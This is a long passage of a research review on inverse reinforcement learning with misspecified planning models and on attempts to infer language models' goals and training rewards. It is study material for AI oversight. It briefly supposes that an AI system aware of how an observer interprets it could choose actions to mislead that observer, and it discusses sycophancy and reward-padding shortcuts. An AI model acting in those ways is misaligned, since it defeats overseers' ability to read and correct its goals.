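The observer in this example chooses between two goals. Inverse reinforcement learning is harder because it searches among all possible reward functions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) analyses how a wrong planning model affects that search.

In this setup, a planning model is a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The agent's real way of planning turns its true reward function into a policy. The observer sees the whole policy, as if after unlimited observation, and looks for a reward function that would produce the same policy under the assumed planning model. Any error in the inferred reward function therefore comes from the assumed planning model or from ambiguity in the behaviour, not from a shortage of data.

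Many differences between the inferred reward function and the true one have no effect on what the agent should do, so requiring an exact match would be too strict. Skalse and Abate use two standards for when reward functions are equivalent. The weaker standard requires them to have the same best policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The stronger standard matters to anyone who can't find a perfect policy and has to choose between imperfect ones.

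Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- **Scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- **Potential shaping** pays the agent a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves. If d is the discount factor, the new reward for a step is the old reward + d × bonus of the next state − bonus of the current state.
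- **Redistribution** moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. If a street leads to the cafe or the library with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 for taking it are equivalent to rewards of 2 and 2.

A planning model is robust to a particular error if, for every possible true reward function, the observer infers an equivalent one. Skalse and Abate also require that all the reward functions the observer could infer be equivalent when the model is correct, and that the agent never do anything the model treats as impossible. The definition is demanding because one counterexample among all possible reward functions means the model is not robust to that error.

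### Errors that do no harm

An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule can still recover the right best policies for many agents that don't follow it. Skalse and Abate proved that, for agents that take every action at least occasionally, this works if and only if the agent takes the best actions most often. For example, if an agent takes the best action nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise, the observer can still work out what it should ideally do.

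An observer can still infer an agent's goal while misjudging how often the agent makes mistakes, or how it distributes them, as long as the right action remains the most common one. The myopic agent in the 1-or-3 example fails this condition because it usually takes the 1, even though waiting is the best action for an agent that values both rewards.

The stronger standard allows much less error. An observer with the Boltzmann rule recovers the full ranking of policies only if the agent also follows the Boltzmann rule, though possibly with a different β. Likewise, in the example of the walker at the fork, a wrong β made the neighbour too cautious but did not change the inferred destination. Skalse and Abate found the same pattern for a close relative of the Boltzmann rule in which the agent also values varied behaviour. The observer can be wrong only about how much the agent values variety.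 An observer who assumes that the agent always acts optimally can't tolerate any error, even under the weaker standard.

Errors about the discount factor, or about where actions lead, violate both standards for almost every planning model in use. The practical importance of this was unclear at first, because the definition only classes reward functions as equivalent or not, and so treats a trivial error and a complete reversal alike. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking, but left the question for later work. Answering it required a way to measure how wrong an inferred reward function is.

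### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Comparing two reward functions number by number gives absurd measures of how much the goals differ. Suppose one walker values the cafe at +1 and the library at −1, and another values them at +100 and −100. They want the same thing, yet the straight-line distance between their reward functions is 140. If one walker instead values the cafe at +0.01 and the library at −0.01, and another has the opposite values, they want opposite things, but the distance is only 0.03.

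Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, introduced a family of distances that avoid this problem. The name is short for "standardised reward comparison". The version that Skalse and Abate use takes three steps:

1. Among all the reward functions that differ from the original only by potential shaping and redistribution, pick the smallest, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared rewards.
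2. Divide it by its size, so that scaling no longer matters.
3. Do the same for the second reward function, then take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, so it is 0 for the first pair of walkers and 1 for the second. Two reward functions at right angles, which have nothing in common, are 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees by Skalse and Abate's own formula. They describe it as nearly a right angle, which overstates it, but it is still a large error.

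The main reason to trust the distance is that it bounds the harm from using the wrong reward function. Switching to a policy that the inferred reward function ranks at least as high as the current one may lose some of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that this loss, as a share of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant multiple of the distance. They also proved that some switch always loses at least a smaller constant multiple of it, so a large distance means that some switch would do a lot of harm. EPIC, an older and widely used distance, provides neither bound. It can place two reward functions almost as far apart as possible even when they rank every policy in the same order.

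### How a tiny error can reverse the answer

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses this distance to show that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors. The first result covers every continuous planning model, meaning one in which a slight change in the reward function changes the policy only slightly, such as the Boltzmann rule. If the possible reward functions include all those of some fixed size, an arbitrarily small difference between the predicted and actual policies can leave the inferred reward function at a distance of almost 1 from the true one.

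Walkers with faint preferences show why a small error in the planning model can reverse the inferred goal. At β = 1, someone who values the cafe at +0.01 and the library at −0.01 turns left 50.5 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference turns left 49.5 per cent of the time. If the planning model is wrong by one percentage point, an observer could mistake one for the other. Ruling out reward functions with very small numbers does not help, because potential shaping can add large rewards that cancel out and leave the preference just as faint. But the reversal looks large partly because the distance measure ignores scale. A walker who hardly cares where she goes loses very little if an observer sends her to the wrong place.

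The result about discount factors is more surprising. Skalse and Abate explain it with a three-state environment in which an agent can go from the first state to the last directly or through the second. Suppose three delivery robots must each choose between driving straight to the depot, which is worth 0, and going through a yard. All three have a discount factor of 0.90, so the reward for leaving the yard counts for 90 per cent of its value.

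| Robot | Reward for entering the yard | Reward for leaving it | Value of the detour at 0.90 | Value at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 901 | −1,000 | +1 | −9 |
| C | −899 | +1,000 | +1 | +11 |

The detour is worth +1 to each robot, so all three behave identically and an observer must draw the same conclusion about each. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 infers rewards that still make the detour worth +1. That is fine for robot A, but robot B's true rewards make the detour a bad choice at 0.91, so an error of 0.01 in the discount factor reverses the preference.

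With larger payments, the standardised reward functions of robots B and C point in almost opposite directions. The distance between them approaches 1, so any single answer must be at least about 0.5 from one of them. Skalse and Abate's theorem generalises this argument. It assumes that the planning model is unaffected by potential shaping, that the agent's actions affect where it goes, and that any reward function is possible. Under these assumptions, even a tiny error in the discount factor means that a distance below 0.5 can't be guaranteed. This holds even if we judge the answer by the agent's own discount factor, because the observer may then pick the wrong one of several reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well.

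In the robot example, reversing a preference worth 1 point takes payments of more than 1 divided by the error in the discount factor, which is 100 points for an error of 0.01 and 10,000 for an error of 0.0001. This worst case requires an agent with enormous rewards that almost exactly cancel at its own discount factor, and few real agents are likely to have such goals. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible reward functions can remove these cases. In their earlier paper, they note that the discount result no longer applies if only one step in the whole environment carries a reward. Such a limit helps only if the agent's actual reward function satisfies it.

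A matching theorem covers mistakes about where actions lead. Skalse and Abate use the example of a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one agent gets +1 for each of these moves, while another gets −1 for moving right and +2 for each diagonal, which also averages +1. If the rewards for the other directions follow the same pattern, the two agents behave identically. An observer who thinks the grid isn't slippery can't tell them apart, but on a grid without slipping the first agent should go right and the second should go left. The theorem also applies when the agent is the one with mistaken beliefs, as when a language model loses track of the board.

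### Conditions under which small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a worst-case result and a more hopeful one. Their observer describes the reward function by one or more parameters, such as the value of a goal, and picks the parameter values that make the observed actions most probable under the assumed planning model. They measure the error in the planning model by its KL divergence from the agent's policy, which is the average, over the agent's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio of true to predicted probability. It is zero when the model and the policy agree.

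In one worst-case example, someone chooses a number between 0 and 1, and an observer tries to infer whether they prefer low or high numbers. The observer sees them choose 1 and infers that they prefer high numbers. In fact they prefer low numbers but vastly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. They are more likely to choose any given number in that interval than any given number outside it, but the interval is so narrow that they rarely choose from it. The assumed planning model is therefore almost perfect overall, yet the inferred preference is the opposite of the true one.

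Hong and colleagues proved that such a person exists for any environment with continuous actions, any assumed planning model and any set of observations. But they build the person's quirk around actions they have already observed. They think such a quirk is unlikely in practice, because people whose behaviour varies smoothly would also favour the numbers just outside the interval.

Their positive result assumes that behaviour does vary smoothly. As a reward parameter changes, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards by at least some amount c. An action that has become less attractive can't become more attractive again as the parameter keeps moving in the same direction. Under this condition, which mathematicians call strong log-concavity:

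average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

In the 1-or-3 example, the observer might try to infer the value of the later reward, which is really 3. The far-sighted model fits the agent's choices best if the later reward is worth 0, so the squared error is 9. The KL divergence is 1.01 and c is 0.105 for values between 0 and 3, so the limit on the squared error is about 19. A fully myopic agent breaks the conditions as Hong and colleagues state them, since its choices don't depend on the later reward, but the inequality still holds here. Even within this limit, the observer can conclude that the later reward is worthless.

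The natural assumption that behaviour changes smoothly with the reward parameter can fail even in simple cases. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid on which moving up is best when this parameter is low or high, but not in between.

Hong and colleagues also proved that the KL divergence grows at most in proportion to an error in the discount factor, or in the agent's beliefs about where actions lead. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems because the assumptions differ. Hong and colleagues set a maximum size for rewards and assume that the data identify a single reward function, which excludes robots B and C. The limit on the divergence can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it allows a KL divergence of 200, far more than would ruin an inference.

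### Experiments with biased and human players

Since these limits are loose, Hong and colleagues ran experiments to see how large the errors are in practice. The first used three grids similar to the 1-or-3 example, with a distant goal worth 3, a nearer waypoint worth 1, and lava to avoid. On 30 per cent of moves, the agent went in a direction it hadn't chosen. The observer had to infer the goal's value and assumed the agent was nearly optimal.

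The simulated agents had one of two biases. Some underestimated how often they would slip, so they took the dangerous route to the goal too readily. Others discounted the future too heavily and preferred the waypoint. In all three grids, the error in the inferred value was small when the KL divergence was small, and it grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's location from how the player flew. The simulated players either misjudged their engines' power or had not finished learning the game. Again, the error in the inferred location shrank as the planning model came closer to the player's behaviour.

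Ten people then played a simplified version. They often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate all ten players and treated it as the true human policy. They mixed this policy with nearly optimal play in different proportions to create a range of planning models, from nearly optimal to an exact copy of the human policy. The error was smaller when the model was closer to the human policy, and no small mismatch caused a large error.

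These results make the worst case look unusual, but the experiments were favourable to the observer. With only one number to infer, there was little room for rewards that cancel out. The mixed models also improved in a straight line towards the correct answer, whereas researchers who refine a planning model may fix one error and introduce another. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' measure of reward error has the same faults as comparing reward functions number by number. They also call the log-concavity condition opaque and note that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether it usually holds.

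Other experiments had similar results. *Human irrationality* tested many planning models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong planning model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves (cited in Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

### What the theorems imply for AI systems

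These theorems apply to any agent with a reward function, human or machine, though Skalse and Abate wrote mainly about inferring human preferences. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* says of inferring human preferences that "we should probably give up on IRL" (inverse reinforcement learning) if errors in the inferred reward aren't roughly proportional to errors in the planning model. Anyone who uses the theorems to argue that observers can't infer the goals of AI systems has to accept the same argument about people.

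A language model that is merely noisier or more consistent than a person poses little problem for goal inference. But one that regularly prefers actions that look good immediately and turn out badly later will mislead an observer who assumes it is far-sighted.

The theorems also show only that an observer can't guarantee a correct inference, not how often the inference fails. Skalse and Abate proved that for most kinds of error in the planning model, the inference goes wrong for at least one reward function. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) overstates this result when it says they showed that a wrong planning model "almost always produces incorrect reward functions". How often the inference goes wrong depends on which reward functions agents really have. Skalse and Abate suggest studying this by choosing a set of reward functions that very likely contains the true one, and checking whether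 the inference works for every member.

Worst cases deserve more weight if the agent might try to mislead the observer. Hong and colleagues dismissed their adversarial person because a real person's quirks are unlikely to match the data so precisely. But an AI system that knew how the observer would interpret its actions could choose them to mislead the observer.

An observer often doesn't need to infer a full reward function. To find out whether a chess player is trying to win or lose, or whether a software agent is trying to finish its task or copy some files, the observer only needs to rank a few named goals. Such a list would leave out strange reward functions like those of Robots B and C, and an error in the planning model would matter only if it made a false goal fit the behaviour better than the true one. A systematic error about how the agent plans can still do this. In the 1-or-3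 example, the list has only two goals, yet the far-sighted observer becomes almost certain of the wrong one.

Watching the agent in several environments can expose a wrong planning model. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an observer who chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. They assume that a single reward function, close to the true one, explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. The inferred reward function then works about as well there as the expert does, apart from an error that shrinks with more data. More demonstrations don't remove the expert's own shortfall, but it can be small. If the only mistake is a wrong β, the shortfall grows at most with the square of the mismatch, so the upper limit for an error of 10 per cent is a twenty-fifth of the limit for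 an error of 50 per cent.

The myopic agent violates this assumption. An observer who assumes the agent is far-sighted would infer that the 3-point reward is worth 0 when it comes later and 3 when it comes immediately. No single reward function fits both environments, so the observer should suspect that the planning model is wrong.

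## What happens when models built for people are fitted to language models?

The theorems about wrong planning models cover the worst cases, so they don't show how well a human-based model would do on a real AI system. Several research groups have tried fitting such models to language models, mostly on tasks where the researchers had set the goal and could check the inference. The results were best when the system made a single choice, such as what to tell a friend about a cake, and worst when it had to reach a goal step by step.

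### A model of polite speech

When a friend asks what they thought of a cake that deserves one star out of five, many people say something like "not amazing" to avoid hurting the friend with the truth or misleading them with a compliment. Erica Yoon and colleagues published a mathematical model of this choice in 2020, and *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fitted it to language models.

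In this model, the action is a remark and the goal is a mixture of three aims, each with its own utility:

- **Informational utility** is high when the remark lets the listener work out the true rating. It is the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to that rating after hearing the remark.
- **Social utility** is high when the remark makes the listener feel good. It is the average number of stars that the listener infers.
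- **Presentational utility** is high when the remark makes the speaker look the way they want to look. The speaker picks an image, a number φ (phi) between 0 for purely kind and 1 for purely informative. The utility is the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to that image.

The speaker multiplies each utility by a weight, adds up the results and picks a remark by the Boltzmann choice rule. The imagined listener also does inverse planning. They assume the remark came from a simpler speaker who cares only about information and kindness, and from it they infer the rating and that speaker's priorities.

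An invented example shows how the weights affect which remark the speaker chooses. It leaves out presentational utility and sets β to 4. A listener who hears "terrible" puts the probability that the cake got one star at 0.9 and expects 1.1 stars on average. For "not amazing" the figures are 0.25 and 2.5 stars, and for "good" they are 0.01 and 4 stars. For a one-star cake, the speaker's choices are as follows.

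| Weights on information and kindness | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" | "Good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 95% | 5% | Almost 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 43% | 55% | 2% |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.3% | 10% | 90% |

An observer who at first considers the three pairs of weights equally likely, and then hears "not amazing", gives the balanced pair a probability of 79 per cent. One remark is therefore fairly good evidence about a speaker's priorities, if the speaker chooses remarks in this way.

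Murthy and colleagues tested two commercial models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. One did not write a reasoning trace, and the other, a newer model, did and was run at two levels of effort. The models read short stories about cakes, poems and presentations worth one to five stars, and chose from eight remarks, made up of four descriptions and their negations. The researchers also asked each model whether each remark was true of each rating, so that the imagined listener would understand the words as that model did.

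They made one change to the equations, which originally assumed that a negated phrase takes the speaker slightly more effort because it is longer. They dropped this assumption because the language models only had to pick a letter.

### Goals set by the prompt

The researchers then told the models to prioritise giving accurate feedback, making someone feel good, or both. This gave the researchers a known goal to compare with the inferred one. For all three companies' models, φ rose sharply when they were told to be informative and fell sharply when they were told to be kind. People given similar instructions shifted much less. Their φ was 0.49 when they tried to be informative, 0.37 when they tried to be kind and 0.36 when they tried to do both.

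Almost the same equations describe people and language models, but the parameters differ and have to be refitted. An observer who kept the parameter values fitted to people would underestimate how strongly an instruction changes a language model's priorities.

The separate weights are harder to interpret. When the models were told to make someone feel good, the main changes were a higher presentational weight and a lower informational weight. Taken literally, these weights describe a speaker trying to look kind rather than be kind. People given the same goal had their lowest presentational weight, 0.44, compared with 0.62 when they tried to be informative. Murthy and colleagues had predicted that a higher presentational weight together with a lower informational weight would be a sign of sycophancy, the tendency to please a user at the expense of the truth. They suggest testing this prediction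 on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

The fit may also separate the social and presentational aims poorly. A flattering remark makes the listener feel good and makes the speaker look kind, so a small quirk in the answers could shift weight from one aim to the other. The researchers warn that the parameters of such a complex model may be hard to infer reliably. An observer should therefore trust the overall shift towards kindness more than any single weight.

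The effect of reasoning is uncertain too. When the prompt included no instruction about goals, φ was about 0.2 higher for models that wrote a reasoning trace than for those that didn't. But the comparison was between different models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and ChatGPT-4o, so other differences in training may explain the gap.

To check the fit, the researchers set aside a fifth of the answers and predicted them from the fitted parameters. The average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameters drawn at random. This means the predicted probability of a remark was typically off by about 17 percentage points instead of 24. The fitted parameters clearly carry some information, but random parameters are a weak baseline. The check does not show whether parameters fitted to people would have predicted the answers equally well, and so could be transferred unchanged, or whether a different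 planning model would have done better. Such a model might simply pick a remark that suits a rating one star above the true one whenever the prompt asks for kindness.

The answers the researchers set aside came from the same models under the same instructions, so the check doesn't test new goals or new kinds of conversation.

A second experiment changed the models' priorities through training instead of instructions. The researchers trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on two feedback datasets. They expected UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, to produce a higher informational weight than Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which puts more emphasis on avoiding harm. It did in both models. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback. The experiment is useful evidence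 because no prompt named the goal, although the researchers predicted only the direction of the difference, not its size.

### Recovering the reward used in training

Developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They build a reward model that scores answers roughly as people would, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. An observer can try to infer this reward from the language model's answers. The developers know the training reward, so they can check the inference against it, though the model may have ended up with a different goal.

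Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Insights from the Inverse*. They trained two very small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from the models' text. They paired non-toxic text from the trained models with toxic text from the original models, and searched for a reward function that scored the trained models' text higher. The search penalised a wrongly ranked pair twice as heavily as it credited a correctly ranked one.

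The inferred rewards classified 84 per cent of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. Training the smaller model on its inferred reward cut the probability of toxic output from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, about as much as training on the original reward did. Neither reward made much difference when used to train the larger model.

These accuracy figures measure agreement with the labels in a dataset of toxic comments, not how well the method recovered the true reward. The inferred rewards scored slightly higher than the true one, but an exact copy would have scored the same, because it would have made the same mistakes.

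The search also produced many different answers. Eight of the 60 versions the researchers saved for the smaller model classified sentences about equally well but scored them differently. Some mainly penalized toxic text, and others mainly rewarded clean text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task, but it is a weakness for an observer trying to identify the model's goal. The observer must also suspect the right goal in advance, because a set of toxic and harmless sentences can't reveal a reward for something else.

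Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) later dealt with this ambiguity in *The Alignment Auditor* by keeping a probability distribution over reward functions instead of choosing one. They assumed that the Boltzmann rule for two options gives the probability that the trained model prefers one answer to another, and used Bayes' rule to update the distribution on five batches of answers in turn. The distribution narrowed with each batch. The inferred reward was more uncertain for text unlike the examples used to fit it, so the uncertainty can serve as a useful warning about such text.

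They then used the inferred reward to train a fresh model, which is a harder test than ranking existing answers. When the reward came from only one batch, the new model avoided toxic words by going off topic, repeating itself or breaking off abruptly. An inferred reward can therefore rank ordinary answers sensibly and still give the wrong result when a system optimises it. Rewards from later batches reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. The method was less accurate when the hidden reward was for helpfulness. It ranked about 73 per cent of pairs correctly, and this hardly improved with a model of 8 billion parameters instead of 1 billion.

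A narrow distribution does not guarantee a correct answer. In the 1-or-3 example, the far-sighted observer also became more certain with every choice, even though its answer was wrong. Bou and colleagues treat a widening distribution as a possible sign of misspecification, but an error that pushes every batch in the same direction would not widen the distribution.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, changed the planning model itself. Developers usually penalise a language model for drifting too far from its original version during training. If k is the strength of this penalty, the finished model's probabilities are:

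new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / k)

This is the Boltzmann rule with one added factor, the model's earlier behaviour. The rule follows mathematically if training reaches the best possible balance between reward and penalty, so there is no need to borrow it from psychology.

Accounting for a model's behaviour before training can reverse an inference about what training rewarded. Suppose a model answered a question confidently 60 per cent of the time before training and 50 per cent afterwards, while cautious answers rose from 10 to 30 per cent. Confident answers fell to 0.83 times their original frequency and cautious ones tripled, so under the formula training rewarded caution more. An observer who applied the plain rule to the final figures would conclude the opposite, because confident answers are still more common.

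Beigi and colleagues trained a network to tell the finished model's answers from the original model's. This gives the reward without calculating every probability. The inferred rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.89 or higher. Models trained on them won between 48 and 52 per cent of comparisons with the models they were meant to reproduce. The researchers also broke the rewards down into recognisable features to find shortcuts that earn reward without improving the answer, such as padding it with extra words.

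The researchers acknowledge that different rewards can produce the same behaviour, so they don't claim to have found the exact one. The method also explains only what changed during training, so the inferred reward would not include an aim that the original model already had and that training didn't change.

All of these methods score a complete answer as a single action, so the observer doesn't need to know whether the model planned its last sentence before writing the first. In a task with many steps, it is much harder to ignore whether the model planned ahead.

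### Inferring values in a grid world

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, the same language model that Arghal and colleagues had tested with a useless key. The two teams share several researchers. In the 2026 study, the agent had to collect the key and open a locked door before it could reach the goal on a nine-by-nine grid. At each step, the agent saw the whole grid and whether it had the key, but not its earlier moves. It made 3,194 decisions in 200 runs.

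The researchers fitted a one-step form of inverse reinforcement learning. They assumed that the agent gives every situation a value and uses the Boltzmann rule to compare the situations that its four moves would lead to. They calculated each value from the language model's internal activity in that situation, and chose the weights for this calculation that best predicted the model's moves. Their observer therefore needed access to the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour.

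The "one-step" planning model can still account for later steps, because the values it uses can include the results of looking ahead. For example, a square can have a high value because it is close to the key. Even a perfect fit would therefore not show how far ahead the agent plans.

Okcu and colleagues fitted one set of values to moves they forced the agent to make before it could reason, and another to its moves after reasoning. In situations not used for fitting, the first set predicted 29.2 per cent of moves and the second 45.2 per cent. Random guessing would get 25 per cent right, but always guessing the most common move could do better. The agent favoured some moves over others, particularly before reasoning, so the researchers caution against comparing the two percentages directly.

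They also fitted the same equations to the best moves, calculated by a program that finds the shortest route. In a separate experiment on a grid with four rooms, this raised accuracy from 45.4 to 96.0 per cent. The agent's internal activity must therefore contain enough information to rank the moves well, and the equations can express that ranking, but they failed to capture the agent's own choices.

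This doesn't prove that the agent had the right values and failed to act on them. The researchers sampled its moves with some randomness, so no model could have predicted them all, whereas the shortest-route program is perfectly consistent. The fit also used thousands of numbers to describe each of only 142 possible situations, so it may have matched random details of the agent's moves that did not recur elsewhere.

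### The belief-action gap

An agent can make a bad move because it is mistaken about its situation, because it wants something else, or because it fails to act on what it believes and wants. The belief-action gap is meant to measure the last of these. The calculation has three steps:

1. Use a probe on the agent's internal activity to estimate how likely it thinks each situation is.
2. For each move, average the inferred value of the result over those situations.
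3. Subtract the average for the move it made from the highest average.

Suppose the agent thinks it is on square 1 with probability 0.8 and on square 2 with probability 0.2. The values of its possible moves are as follows.

| Move | Value from square 1 | Value from square 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Right | 1 | 3 | 1.4 |

If the agent moves right, the belief-action gap is 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2. An agent that knew where it was would move up from square 1 and right from square 2, for an average of 2.2, so uncertainty reduces the average by a further 0.6.

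Across all 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after, while the cost of uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314. In situations absent from the probe's training data, its best guess about the agent's position was exactly right 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make an agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs and values without giving it a more precise estimate of its position.

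The gap may have fallen partly because of how they measured it. They inferred the values from the agent's own moves, so values that fit those moves better automatically leave a smaller gap. A vaguer belief can also shrink the gap, because averaging over many situations tends to make the moves look more alike. The gap fell by a similar proportion on the 2,465 decisions for which all the probe's best guesses were correct both before and after reasoning, but the estimated beliefs became vaguer on those decisions too.

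Some individual mistakes are easier to interpret. In three cases, the agent tried to walk into a wall. If a person did this, an observer would probably assume they hadn't seen the wall, but under the fitted equations, the move would count as a preference for staying put. When the researchers asked the agent whether that direction was blocked, it correctly answered yes. Lack of information is therefore no longer an obvious explanation, although they asked separately from the original decision, so the agent may not have used this knowledge when it moved.

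The reasoning trace strongly affects the moves. When the researchers combined the prompt for one decision with the start of the reasoning from another, the agent gave the move from the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move 0.13 to 0.17. In another test, they added a sentence saying that the agent's second choice was correct. This changed its preferred move every time its confidence in its eventual move was below 70 per cent, and in 62.5 per cent of cases when its confidence was at least 95 per cent. A careless sentence in the trace could therefore decide a move, and an observer who fits values to moves alone would mistake the effect of that sentence for a preference.

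### What the useless key adds

Arghal and colleagues compared the same language model with an ideal planner instead of fitting values to it. When the key was needed, the agent collected it and reached the goal in every run, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were optimal.

Even when the key was useless, three quarters of the agent's mistakes took it towards the key. This could easily mislead an observer. Suppose the observer expects half of the agent's mistakes to be towards the key if it is merely careless, and three quarters if it also wants the key. After 50 mistakes, three quarters of them towards the key, the odds favour the second explanation by about 700 to 1. That calculation is correct if those are the only two explanations, but it leaves out the possibility that the agent is distracted, which would produce the same mistakes.

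The researchers suggest that the agent learned to associate keys with progress in games and didn't fully suppress the association when the prompt gave it another goal. They also built grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of these runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of them, compared with 75.5 per cent on matching grids without a key. The pickup rate alone is weak evidence of attraction to the key, because the agent may have favoured that route anyway. On average, its paths on matching grids with and without the key shared about two thirds of their squares, but repeated runs on the same grid would also differ somewhat.

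The researchers then examined the agent's internal activity to see whether its mistakes made sense given its beliefs. They trained a probe to predict the contents of every square, producing a rough map of the grid as the agent seemed to represent it. The map was about 70 per cent accurate. It usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions but often got the walls wrong.

On average, 57.9 per cent of the agent's mistaken moves would have been optimal if this map of the grid had been correct. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. An observer who assumes the agent's picture of the grid is accurate would therefore misread some of its moves.

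The share of mistakes that the map explains needs to be compared with what chance would produce. Several of the four moves can be optimal on a given map, so even an unrelated map would make some mistakes look sensible. The true grid also predicted the agent's moves slightly better overall than the decoded one, at 87 per cent compared with 82.5 per cent. The researchers attribute this to using only the single most likely position for the agent and the goal. Allowing several likely positions explained more moves, but adding candidates makes any move easier to explain.

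The probes also detected traces of a plan. Before the agent began reasoning, a second decoder predicted the agent's first five moves exactly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent expected by chance. After the agent had reasoned, the decoder was better at predicting the next move but worse at predicting sequences of five or more. An observer may therefore find the clearest evidence of the agent's longer plans before it has written anything.

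None of this explains why the agent moved towards the useless key, because the researchers used the probes only on grids without keys. Repeating the analysis with a key present could help. If the decoded goal shifted towards the key, the agent was probably confused about where to go. If the decoded goal stayed in the right place, the key was more likely a distraction or a minor goal.

### Comparing the results

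The studies differ in how many steps the system had to take and in what the observer knew.

| Study | What the system chose | What the observer used | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murthy and colleagues | One remark | Answers | After refitting |
| Bou and colleagues | One complete answer | Answers before and after training, and features of the text | After refitting |
| Beigi and colleagues | One complete answer | Answers before and after training | After adding the model's earlier habits |
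| Okcu and colleagues | A series of moves | Moves and internal activity | Weak, even after refitting |
| Arghal and colleagues | A series of moves | Moves, compared with an ideal planner | Unchanged on easy grids, weaker in mazes |

The success with polite speech is weak evidence about planning. The politeness model covers only how the listener will take one remark, so the speaker has no later moves to foresee. In the 1-or-3 example, a far-sighted agent and a myopic one behaved identically when both rewards were available immediately. Likewise, a language model could choose the same remarks as people and still plan quite differently over a long conversation. When Chen and colleagues fitted a human model to four-in-a-row, a game that does require planning, they had to replace the part that represents looking ahead.

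An ideal planner with no fitted parameters accounted for nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's moves on Arghal and colleagues' easier grids, while Okcu and colleagues predicted fewer than half of the same model's moves after fitting thousands of weights. The scores are not directly comparable, because any of several equally good moves counts as a match in the first, while the second requires the exact move. Still, the contrast suggests that the low figure partly reflects how Okcu and colleagues estimated values, and does not show that the agent plans in a way no simple model can describe. In the hardest mazes, where only one route was possible, the share of optimal moves fell to about two thirds, and this is where an observer most needs a realistic account of the agent's mistakes.

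A good fit also doesn't show that the inferred goal belongs to the system. Language models learn from text in which people balance honesty and kindness, so a formula that describes people may fit a language model because the model imitates them. In some of the politeness tests, the prompt asked what a named person would be most likely to say. The inferred weights could then describe that character rather than the language model. The tests with explicit instructions show that an observer can recover a goal assigned in the prompt, but not that the same method would find a goal that the system had and nobody had mentioned.

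A harder test would give the remarks made-up names, define each one, and check whether the same weights still predict the choices. A model repeating familiar polite phrases would probably do worse, while one weighing the effects on the listener should adapt.

An observer also may not need to settle on one explanation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* focuses on the set of actions that an AI system might take, given what the observer doesn't know about the system's model of the world. With the useless key, the observer would ask what the agent might do on the next grid if it was confused, if it was distracted or if it really wanted the key, and prepare for all three.

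## Can the observer's planning model be adapted or learned?

An observer can replace a planning model that doesn't suit an AI system, because Bayes' rule works with any planner that a computer can run. Chen and colleagues did this when they fitted a myopic model to language models playing four-in-a-row, but they knew that the players were trying to win. An observer who knows neither the goal nor the planner has to infer both from the same behaviour.

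### Planning a little, acting and planning again

Many methods of goal inference work out the best way to reach every candidate goal and then allow for random mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assumed a less capable planner, which works in a cycle:

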